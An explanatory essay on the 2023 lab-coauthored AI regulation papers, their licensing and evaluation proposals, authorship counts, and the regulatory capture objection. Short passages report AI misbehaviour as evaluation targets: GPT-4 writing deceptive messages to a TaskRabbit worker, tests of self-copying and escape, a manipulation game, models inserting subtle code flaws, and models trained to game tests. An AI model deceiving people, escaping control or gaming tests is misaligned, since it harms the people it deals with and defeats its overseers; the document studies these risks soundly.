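# AI Lab Staff as Co-authors of Regulation Proposals, and the Regulatory Capture Objection

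## The 2023 papers, their authors and the objection to them

In 2023, employees of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems co-wrote two papers urging governments to oversee those systems. The most relevant companies here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed that developers test their models for the ability to cause harm on a very large scale, and that governments build rules around those tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) outlined a system of regulation with safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcement, possibly a licence.

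Both are multi-lab papers, meaning that staff of two or more of these companies wrote them with outside researchers. Critics think this risks regulatory capture, where policy goes against the public interest because the regulated industry influenced policymakers.

### Three terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, which might be able to cause severe harm. A frontier lab is a company that builds one. The two papers define a frontier model differently. Shevlane and colleagues define it as a model that roughly matches or beats the average of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues define it as a highly capable "foundation model" (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public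 safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they had in mind would be taken before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They did not think any model then in use met their definition. Some of Anderljung's group would have preferred a definition closer to Shevlane's, and the group conceded that its wording was too loose to put into a law.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. The capabilities Shevlane and colleagues list include finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to build weapons and spreading copies of itself. A few such tests already existed. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread copies of themselves before their wider release. During the GPT-4 work, the team also used the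 model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Google DeepMind was running a game called "Make-me-say", in which the model has to steer an unsuspecting human partner into saying a particular word. These tests measure what a model can do, and Shevlane and colleagues expected it to be harder to determine what a model is inclined to do.

Licensing forbids developing or releasing a model without prior permission from a public authority, whereas ordinary enforcement punishes a company only after it has broken a rule. Anderljung and colleagues compare it with the permissions that governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licensing worries critics more than any other tool in the two papers because a company without a licence is shut out of the market, so whoever influences the conditions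 of the licence influences who gets to compete.

### From the February workshop to the July paper

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months legislators who had paid little attention to AI wanted to regulate it. Work on the proposals had already begun. In February 2023 the May authors held an online discussion of their topic, and Jade Leung of OpenAI, who later signed both papers, helped organise a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. So the May paper, at least, did not begin as a response to events in Congress that spring.

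The US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. The transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. The agency would also set safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Altman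 also proposed mandatory audits by independent experts.

He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not for what the models of 2023 could do. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that it would be a mistake to adopt rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. The industry was also divided. Marcus backed a new agency, while Montgomery opposed one and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology.

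Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the senator recommendations of people who would be qualified. The room laughed, but within a few minutes a legislator had asked a company both what the rules should be and who should run them.

Senators liked what they heard. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a commentary from that week, described the licensing proposal as the centrepiece of Altman's testimony and quoted the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, calling him "night and day compared to other CEOs". (The mood did not last. When Altman testified again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) found his message "worlds away" from that of 2023.)

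The May paper came out later the same month. The July paper cited the hearing in support of licensing, in a footnote that also cited two opinion polls and a call for a licensing regime from the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The most prominent advocate of licensing at the hearing was the employer of several of the paper's authors.

Governments moved quickly in the following months. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter restatement of the July paper by two of its lead authors, list the main steps. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In October, an executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure the July paper had offered as an example of a possible threshold. In November, 28 governments, including those of China and the United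 States, signed a declaration at Bletchley in England that singled out frontier models as a possible source of catastrophic harm. Anderljung and Korinek present these steps as signs of a growing consensus, not as results of their own work. The shared threshold and the shared term "frontier" are weak evidence of who influenced whom, particularly because the same fairly small group of people was advising everybody.

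### Who wrote them

How far these are industry papers depends on which one is meant and on how one counts. The title pages give each author's affiliation at the time:

| Affiliation | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
| Cohere For AI | 0 | 1 |
| Universities, think tanks, non-profits, a law firm | 8 | 16 |
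| Total | 21 | 24 |

Thirteen of the May paper's 21 authors were at the three frontier labs, ten of them at Google DeepMind. The other eight include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center.

The proportions are reversed on the July paper, where six of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Adding Microsoft and Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, brings the number to eight, a third of the total. The OpenAI count is debatable in two cases. It includes Gillian Hadfield, who listed OpenAI last among four affiliations, after the University of Toronto and two research institutes. It leaves out Yonadav Shavit, who appears under Harvard but did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI. No one from Anthropic is an author, although the acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, the company's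 one author on the May paper. The common summary that all three labs co-wrote the proposals is therefore true of the May paper and of the two papers taken together, but not of the July paper alone, which is the one that discusses licensing at length.

A count of names is a poor guide to who did the work, but the July paper's title page is unusually informative. The authors credit six people with significant contributions that included setting the paper's direction. Three were at labs: Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind. The other three were Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Anton Korinek of the Brookings Institution and the University of Virginia, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Only Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe are credited with writing and research, and two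 of those three worked for OpenAI. The remaining 18 authors may have done anything from drafting to giving detailed feedback or attending a workshop on a draft. Lab staff were therefore a minority of all the authors but half of the six credited with significant contributions. The two authors listed as contacts, Anderljung and Korinek, both came from outside the labs.

Seven people signed both papers, and each group of authors thanks several members of the other in its acknowledgements. Altogether 38 people wrote one or both, 17 of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. As expert opinion, the papers are probably better read as the work of one network of researchers than of two groups that reached similar views independently.

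The July authors anticipated some of this and attached a disclaimer. They wrote that, given the size of the group, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim in the paper and does not commit anyone's employer to anything. This establishes only that a sentence from the paper cannot be presented as the position of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or even as the firm view of a particular author. The section on open questions also mentions disagreements within the group.

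The disclaimer does not settle whether the companies influenced the proposals. An employee can write in a personal capacity and still share the company's assumptions about which risks are serious, which remedies are practical and which costs are acceptable. The disclaimer also leaves unclear whether any company reviewed the text before publication or allotted staff time to it. None of this shows that the companies steered the result. People who take AI policy jobs at a lab often want regulation for its own sake, and some of the outside authors may have wanted stricter or laxer rules than the lab employees did. The affiliations show that lab employees had the opportunity to shape the proposals. Readers can judge whether they used it in their employers' favour only from the contents of the proposals and the companies' later actions.

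### The objection

The textbook case of capture involves an agency and the firms it supervises. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, uses the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal body that once controlled American airline routes and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. Applied to AI, the objection takes two forms. In the first, often called entry-barrier capture, the leading labs back strict rules because they can afford to comply and their rivals cannot, so a licence meant to protect the public instead protects OpenAI or Google from start-ups and from developers who give their models away. In the second, corrosive capture, the labs' influence makes the rules or their enforcement weaker than the public needs, and the companies gain a government seal of approval for roughly what they would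 have done anyway. The evidence for each form differs, because a company should welcome demanding requirements in the first case and resist them in the second. The two can also occur together, as in the rules Marcus described at the May hearing, which amount to a kind of greenwashing and change little except that small players can no longer afford to take part.

At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said more bluntly that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. He proposed letting people who had been harmed sue the companies instead.

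In the July paper, Anderljung and colleagues also warn that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and that rules informed by industry expertise may lean towards industry. In their restatement, Anderljung and Korinek repeat that the market for the most advanced systems may become more concentrated, and suggest subsidies for smaller developers and the use of antitrust law. These concessions make it hard to accuse them of hiding the problem. It remains unclear whether their remedies would be enough, or whether a legislature that adopted licensing would also introduce the subsidies.

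In 2023 lab employees had helped write papers about what a law might contain. The argument resumed in October 2026 over a bill drafted by a lab, when the news site Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it read like the company's business interests winning out. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas in the form of a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes that reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

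## What the papers asked governments to do

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for regulating a model before anyone puts it to a risky use, such as policing. A model can have abilities its developer did not expect. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites, against Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to begin during a model's training and continue after its release.

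The paper states firmly that self-regulation will not be enough, but it is much less definite about what should replace it. It presents licensing as one option among several, and most of its sentences on the subject contain "could" or "may". It does not demand immediate licensing.

Shevlane and colleagues write mainly about testing, but they end with a short list of suggestions for governments. They suggest that policymakers track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside evaluation, require external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems, and include the tests in the rules on releasing AI.

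### Standards, information and enforcement

The July proposal has three building blocks: safety standards, a flow of information to regulators, and some way of making companies comply.

Anderljung and colleagues expect AI developers, together with academics and civil society groups, to develop the standards by trying out safety measures. The better measures would become best practice, then national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. At a minimum, they want AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives to take part. They do not list smaller AI companies or developers who give their models away, although a standard that only large firms can afford would hurt these groups most. This process also gives the labs an early advantage, because the first draft of a standard would often be something a lab already does.

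For the second block, "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests that regulators could invite or require companies to disclose information about their models, audit companies against established frameworks, and protect employees who report safety problems. In 2023, most of what governments could learn about AI models came from private and non-profit efforts. The paper adds that a regulator holding sensitive details about frontier models would become a target for theft, so it should collect only what it needs and show it to few people.

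The paper describes enforcement options of increasing strictness. Under the least strict, companies follow the standards voluntarily, and an outside body may certify that they do. The paper says this helps build up auditors and habits that stricter rules can use later, but would probably not be enough for frontier models.

The next, stricter option in "Frontier AI Regulation" is to make the standards mandatory by law and have a supervisory authority punish companies that break them. The authority could request documents, inspect sites and order audits. It could publish the names of offenders, fine them or, in bad cases, shut them out of the market. The precedents come mostly from finance. American and European authorities publish their decisions against insider traders, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar a person from serving as a director of a listed company. As an example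 of conduct that would justify the harshest penalties, the paper describes a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. The paper does not specify which agency should have these powers.

Licensing is the top rung.

### A licence to release and a licence to build

A deployment licence would allow a company to release a new frontier model widely, provided it had shown that it met the safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues compare this with, among other things, medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing, and European banking, which requires a licence that supervisors can revoke. They mention only in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the company. Drug approval is closer to the first, since regulators approve one product at a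 time, while a banking licence admits a firm to the whole business. Licensing companies would matter more to a start-up, which would need permission to operate as a frontier developer at all.

A development licence would come earlier, before training. The stated reasons were that thieves can steal a model before its release, that companies use unreleased models internally and test them on paid workers, which blurs the line between building and releasing them, and that some models may never go on general release but could still have large effects. To get the licence, a company might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks of each training run before starting it.

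The authors admit that governments require permission to develop something less often than permission to sell it. They offer two precedents from the United States. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even to test it, and flies under restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. These are reasonable precedents for controlling a dangerous object during research, but weaker ones for deciding when a model counts as dangerous, since pathogen rules work from a list of known agents and the authors are worried about abilities that nobody has yet identified.

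"Frontier AI Regulation" says licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It warns that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It also says requirements should not weigh too heavily on new entrants, and suggests that the government could provide subsidies and support to smaller organisations.

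An appendix adds an exemption for models below a coverage threshold, the amount of computing, revenue or spending above which a rule applies to a developer. This is probably the protection that would matter most to small firms. The example threshold is 10^26 training operations, far more than a university laboratory or an ordinary start-up would have used. The authors estimated that the computing alone would cost nearly $100 million or more.

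The exemption could narrow in two ways. Someone could take a freely available model from just below the threshold and train it further, so the paper suggests minimal requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. It also suggests that the threshold could fall over time, as better methods get more capability out of the same computing. Both ideas make sense as safety measures, but they would also cover developers whom the initial threshold exempts, and the first applies specifically to those who release their models openly.

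### Four minimum standards

Anderljung and colleagues want developers to meet at least four standards, however those standards are enforced. Developers should assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, follow set protocols that tie its release to the assessed risk, and monitor it afterwards.

The risk assessment has two main parts. Dangerous-capability evaluations examine what harm the model could enable, and controllability tests examine how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Under the proposal, a capability would count as dangerous only if access to the model created a significantly higher risk of harm than there would be without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. This test is sensible, but it relies heavily on judgement, because whoever applies it has to estimate how hard the task would be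 without the model.

Third-party evaluators, organisations independent of the lab, would test its models or audit its practices. They need expertise, extensive access to the model, money and enough time, since a shallow audit can create false confidence. They should publish their results or pass them to a regulator. The paper does not specify who should choose or pay them.

After release, a developer might repeat a lighter version of the assessment every three months and before any large update. It should also be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not publishing the model openly until doing so looks safe enough. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it easily, but one that has published its model for download cannot, so this standard would burden open developers more even if it applied to everyone.

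The protocols for release take the form of four risk levels. The authors offer them as an example of how such a scheme could work:

| Assessed risk | What happens to the model | Example given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restrictions from frontier AI rules | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Limits on passing the model to high-risk parties and careful monitoring; after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, it could move up to the first row | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
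| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on further training and bans on some applications | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | No release; protection against theft; possible deletion; further experiments perhaps only with a regulator's approval | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

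The difference between the second and third rows could be worth a great deal of money to a lab. The paper asks for "procedural rigor and fairness" in the classification but does not say who assigns a model to a row. If the lab classifies its own model and the regulator only checks the paperwork, the regime is close to self-regulation. If the regulator classifies the model, it needs staff who can argue with the lab about the test results.

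As evidence that the standards had support, the authors cite a survey of 51 experts in AI safety and governance, published in May 2023 under the title *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. ("AGI labs" are companies trying to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) The agreement was overwhelming:

| What labs should do | Share who somewhat or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
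| Assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release | 98% |
| Commission outside audits and adversarial testing | 98% |
| Monitor released systems closely | 98% |
| Assess risks before training | 94% |
| Pause development if tests detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 93% |
| Accept outside audits of their governance | 87% |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 84% |

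The survey asked what labs should do, and it shows that specialists in this field broadly agreed on good practice. It does not show that they wanted regulation, because a person can want every lab to commission audits without wanting a law that requires them, let alone a licence. It is also not evidence that the public, smaller developers or specialists in regulation agreed, and it is not evidence for or against regulatory capture. The survey was not independent of the proposal, because its lead author, Jonas Schuett, also signed the July paper. The footnotes that report the results omit how many of the 51 respondents worked at a lab.

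### One model's path from plan to release

Together, the two papers set out most of a complete procedure. Suppose a government has adopted both licences and the main suggestions from the May paper, and a lab plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

The state makes the first decision, which training runs the rules cover, by setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers plan their computing carefully, so a lab knows before it starts training whether the rules apply.

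The lab then studies its earlier models and some small experimental ones to try to forecast what the large model will be able to do. Shevlane and colleagues want these results to go into a written assessment of the risks of training. The state decides whether to grant the development licence based on the lab's security and its procedures for handling risk. Shevlane and colleagues write that in a mature system, if the smaller models have shown warning signs, going ahead with a potentially risky training run could also require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. This is one of the boldest ideas in either paper, since it would let an outsider stop a model before it exists, but it gets only one sentence. They do not say whether the auditor or the regulator should decide.

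Training takes months, and the lab tests the model at intervals. If a test turns up something worrying, the lab decides whether to investigate the cause, change its training methods, settle for a smaller model or pause. The paper advises companies to plan for such interruptions and to avoid promising customers or investors a release date.

Once the model is trained, evidence comes from three groups. The lab's own staff run tests, which the May paper describes as irreplaceable because insiders know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers explore the model, probably through an online interface. Independent auditors test it to judge whether it is safe to release. The paper suggests that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum length for this stage, including the time that outsiders get. It does not propose a figure, though a three-day minimum would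 be a very different rule from a three-month one.

The lab might want to use the model internally in the meantime, for instance to help its engineers write code. Shevlane and colleagues think even this could require testing first, because a capable model might insert subtle flaws into the code.

The lab then prepares a pre-release assessment that combines the test results with its case that the release is safe. Someone assigns the model to one of the four risk levels, and the state grants or refuses the deployment licence. If the model has some severe risks and some safe uses, the lab builds the required safeguards and gives users access gradually. The lab keeps monitoring the model and can restrict or withdraw it if new problems appear. The state can revoke the licence. If the release was unsafe and this could have been recognised beforehand, an outside auditor could examine how the lab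 came to approve it.

On this path the state has real power at the threshold, the two licences and the revocation. But nearly all of the evidence comes from the lab, or from outsiders using the access the lab gives them. An official who wanted to refuse a licence would usually have to argue from the applicant's own test results. The May paper addresses part of this danger. It warns that a company might train a model to pass the tests, by accident or on purpose, and compares the deliberate version with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. It suggests that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

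### The passages on capture

Anderljung and colleagues want governments to invest in hiring people who understand frontier AI. Their main argument about capture is that a regulator with too little expertise depends on the companies for its understanding of the technology, which makes capture more likely and enforcement weaker. They discuss capture in a few sentences of their section on enforcement, in one footnote and in two entries in a list of possible unintended consequences.

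They do not think that expertise solves everything. Even a well-informed regulator can end up strengthening the companies already in the market, and they write that the design of regulation should ensure this is "actively combated". The footnote lists four policies to consider:

- involving a wide range of interest groups in making the rules;
- relying on independent expertise and regularly reassessing the regulations;
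- making former regulators wait for a "cooling off" period before they work for the companies they regulated;
- rotating staff between roles inside the regulator.

The list of unintended consequences adds two remedies for the concentration of power: authority to act against abuses of market dominance, and government support for wide access to low-risk AI. It also contains the most demanding recommendation on the subject, that governments seek detailed input from academia and civil society before they begin to implement any of the proposals.

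These passages are less detailed than the rest of the paper. They give no length for the cooling-off period, and no amount or source of funds for the subsidies to small firms. Elsewhere the paper suggests a threshold of 10^26 operations, a review every three months and a monitoring period of 12 months, and it cites the regulation on experimental aircraft by section number. But it is just as vague about which agency should be in charge, and it says that many practical details remain for others to work out. The difference probably reflects the fact that this group knew AI safety best, and is weak evidence of any wish to protect the labs.

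The footnote's content is a bigger problem than its brevity. The cooling-off rule covers officials who leave for a company but not lab employees who join the regulator, although a government that follows the paper's advice to recruit frontier expertise would find much of it at the labs. The footnote also doesn't address the stage at which companies try out the practices that later become standards. Those practices would shape the rules before there was a regulator whose staff could be rotated or made to observe a cooling-off period.

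The main text of the May paper advises frontier developers to "educate policymakers" and take part in discussions of standards, so that governments become better able to write regulations, but it does not discuss regulatory capture. The July paper treats the labs' expertise as a possible source of bias. Both views can be right, because a government that knew little about frontier models in 2023 had to learn from somebody, and the people who knew most had an interest in what it learned.

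### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how detailed the requirements should be, which the 2023 papers had left open. It distinguishes a principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", from a rule, such as a limit of 70 miles per hour. Three of its five authors had signed at least one of the 2023 papers, and none listed a lab as an affiliation.

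They recommend starting mostly with principles, such as that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Some requirements, such as what information a company must report, could be specific from the start. But they argue that legislators, regulators and standards bodies did not yet know enough to write a detailed safety framework, meaning a policy that sets out which test results trigger which safeguards. They recommend that regulators begin by overseeing the frameworks the labs had written for themselves.

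This lets the labs make the first attempt at defining what counts as safe enough. Schuett and colleagues try to balance it with close supervision. Regulators would have access to information and the power to correct a company's practices, and might permanently base staff in its offices. Independent organisations would test the models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. The paper recommends that the regulator keep more of the detailed work where industry dominates a standards body. It takes no position on licensing.

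They openly assume that the labs' incentives differ from the public interest, but are unsure whether this favours principles or detailed rules, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. They base their choice mainly on who has the expertise. They contrast AI with American nuclear power, where regulation began with detailed rules. Nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas with AI the industry started out knowing more than the regulators.

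The paper mentions regulatory capture in one sentence of its list of assumptions, which tells regulators to be aware of the concern. Shortly before that, it calls a collaborative relationship with developers vital. Its approach depends on avoiding capture even more than detailed rules would. An inspector can enforce a speed limit without knowing much about cars, but a regulator enforcing "acceptable risk" has to know enough to tell a lab that its safety case is not good enough. The paper asks governments to build up that expertise urgently, because in 2024 most of it was still inside the companies.

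## The theory of capture and how critics applied it to the labs

Economists and lawyers who studied railways, oil refiners, banks and drug companies developed three lines of work on regulatory capture. Two match the two forms of the objection, entry-barrier and corrosive capture. The third concerns facts, vocabulary and reputation, and can apply even when everybody means well. Critics of the labs have drawn on all three, often without separating them.

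### Why a firm might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Only the state can compel people, so firms gain from influencing it. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will seek control over entry, because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of the money. One of his examples was interstate trucking in the United States, where the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely. Would-be truckers were still filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

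His study of truck weights is closer to the AI case, because those rules had a public purpose. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Heavy trucks damage roads, but they also take freight from railways. Stigler compared the limits on four-wheel trucks in 48 states and found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where highways were better, and where the average rail journey was longer, so that trucks and trains competed less. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states, though only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road damage can't explain why a truck in Texas or Louisiana could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

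Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, he never used the phrase in it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of its five weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman had already produced a more moderate version in 1976. In his model an official sets a price p to maximise political support M(p, π), which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit π. At the best price for the official,

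M_p + M_π × (dπ/dp) = 0,

where M_p and M_π are the changes in support from a slightly higher price and a slightly higher profit. M_p is negative and M_π is positive, so dπ/dp has to be positive. Profit would still be rising if the price went up a little more, which means that the official has stopped short of the price a monopolist would choose. The industry gets something, but voters limit how much.

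Peltzman later stressed that rules that improve health or safety can still hurt competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples of drug trials and the American banking reforms of 2010, whose costs large firms could bear more easily than small ones. This claim is probably the most useful one for AI. A testing requirement could make the public safer and also help OpenAI against a start-up, so evidence of one effect would not rule out the other.

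It remains to explain why a firm would welcome a rule that costs it money too. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a dominant firm surrounded by small competitors. When the small firms' costs go up, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm profits if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost:

Δp > ΔAC

The rivals don't have to leave the market, and the dominant firm doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman mention a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. How far the price rises depends partly on customers, and the firm gains little if they would rather buy less than pay more. In the model, the measure can also make people want the product more and leave consumers better off even at a higher price. A safety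 standard that gave people good reason to trust AI models might do that.

Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that most work in this tradition concerns costs that rise with each unit sold. Fixed costs matter more for frontier AI. A dangerous-capability evaluation costs roughly the same whether the model ends up with a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an account of the political coalitions behind regulation. Yandle, executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer agency, had reviewed the cost of proposed regulations in an earlier government job. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose expensive rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds,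 and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the bars are their competition. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. The coalition works best when the public concern is real, since the bootleggers profit from a law that the Baptists justify. Reason magazine's page on Yandle lists an article that describes AI regulation in these terms.

### A worked example

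A large lab gains from a rule if the extra profit from having fewer or weaker rivals exceeds its own cost of compliance. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a large lab earns $2 billion a year from its most advanced models and a start-up earns $60 million. An open-weight developer, which publishes its models for anyone to download, earns $20 million from support contracts. A new rule requires tests, audits and security measures that cost every developer $100 million a year. The two smaller firms would lose money, so they stop building advanced models. The lab makes $40 million in profit from customers who leave the start-up. It gains another $150 million from the open-weight developer's exit, because the free model had been holding down the lab's prices. The lab gains $190 million in total and pays $100 million to comply, so it ends up $90 million ahead.

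Small changes to the rule reverse the result:

| Version of the rule | Who stops building advanced models | Lab's gain from rivals ($m) | Lab's cost ($m) | Net effect on lab ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m for every developer | Both small firms | 190 | 100 | +90 |
| Start-up exempt | Open-weight developer | 150 | 100 | +50 |
| Open-weight developer exempt | Start-up | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| Both exempt | Nobody | 0 | 100 | −100 |
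| Cost set at 5% of profit | Nobody | 0 | 100 | −100 |

In this example, most of the lab's gain comes from removing the firm with the smallest profit. An exemption for start-ups would therefore not resolve the objection if open-weight developers still had to comply. The number of large labs also matters. If three of them shared the $190 million equally and each paid $100 million, each would lose about $37 million. If compliance cost $5 million instead of $100 million, both small firms would stay and the lab would lose $5 million.

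### The critics of licensing

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, answered the July paper within days. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee will therefore have to keep the model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company will still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service, and can use it to build the next one. Howard argues that a development licence makes this worse, because a newcomer would need permission even to try to match the leaders. It would also create a licensing board with the final say over who builds the technology, which he calls "an extremely strong path to regulatory capture".

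Howard is less worried about the labs' profits than about their power. He says that if AI is merely an important technology, the worst result would be some unnecessary rules and capture of a fairly valuable market, and "we can live with that". He is more afraid of a few companies controlling AI if it becomes the most powerful technology in history. He would regulate risky uses instead, and would require disclosure when anyone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

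The first step of his argument is the weakest. Anderljung and colleagues asked developers to assess risks, not to give a guarantee, and their example scheme put no extra restrictions on models at the lowest risk level. But Howard is right about the higher levels, where an open-weight developer could not provide the required safeguards however much it spent. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't check their identities or stop them from training it further.

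A month before the July paper, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) criticised the general idea of letting only licensed companies build the most advanced models, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. The two Princeton computer scientists argued that licensing would leave the field to a handful of companies and would not stop malicious developers, who could ignore it. They also noted that computing gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to the same standard cost 44 times less in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, could be trained for under $1 million, using 384 processors for 60 days, though this uses the low end of the rental prices they give and the high end comes to about $2.3 million. They conceded that a compute threshold might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most.

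The claims that a rule can't be enforced and that it will crush competition are compatible if the rule binds respectable firms, which have offices and customers, but misses people who hide. The size of the effect on competition then matters, and Falcon is not much help in judging it. Training Falcon cost about a hundredth of what Anderljung and colleagues estimated for a run at their example threshold, so a licence requirement set at that level would not have applied to it.

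The accusation became more personal in the autumn of 2023. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Senate in a written statement that large companies were interested in "hyping up fear" to get licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He accepted that some people who voiced such fears were sincere. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he had also told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. In an October post, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already applied Yandle's story to AI that June in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were chief executives who wanted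 the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competition.

By 2025 the argument had reached the White House. The Washington Examiner quotes David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The newspaper itself complained that Anthropic had endorsed disclosure laws, new liability costs and limits on chip exports, which it said would all hinder competitors. Erickson repeated the charge in The Alpena News in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside audits. He argues that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a start-up cannot, while legal liability grows with what a product does. As the last row of the table above shows, a burden that grows with the size of the business does not drive out small firms.

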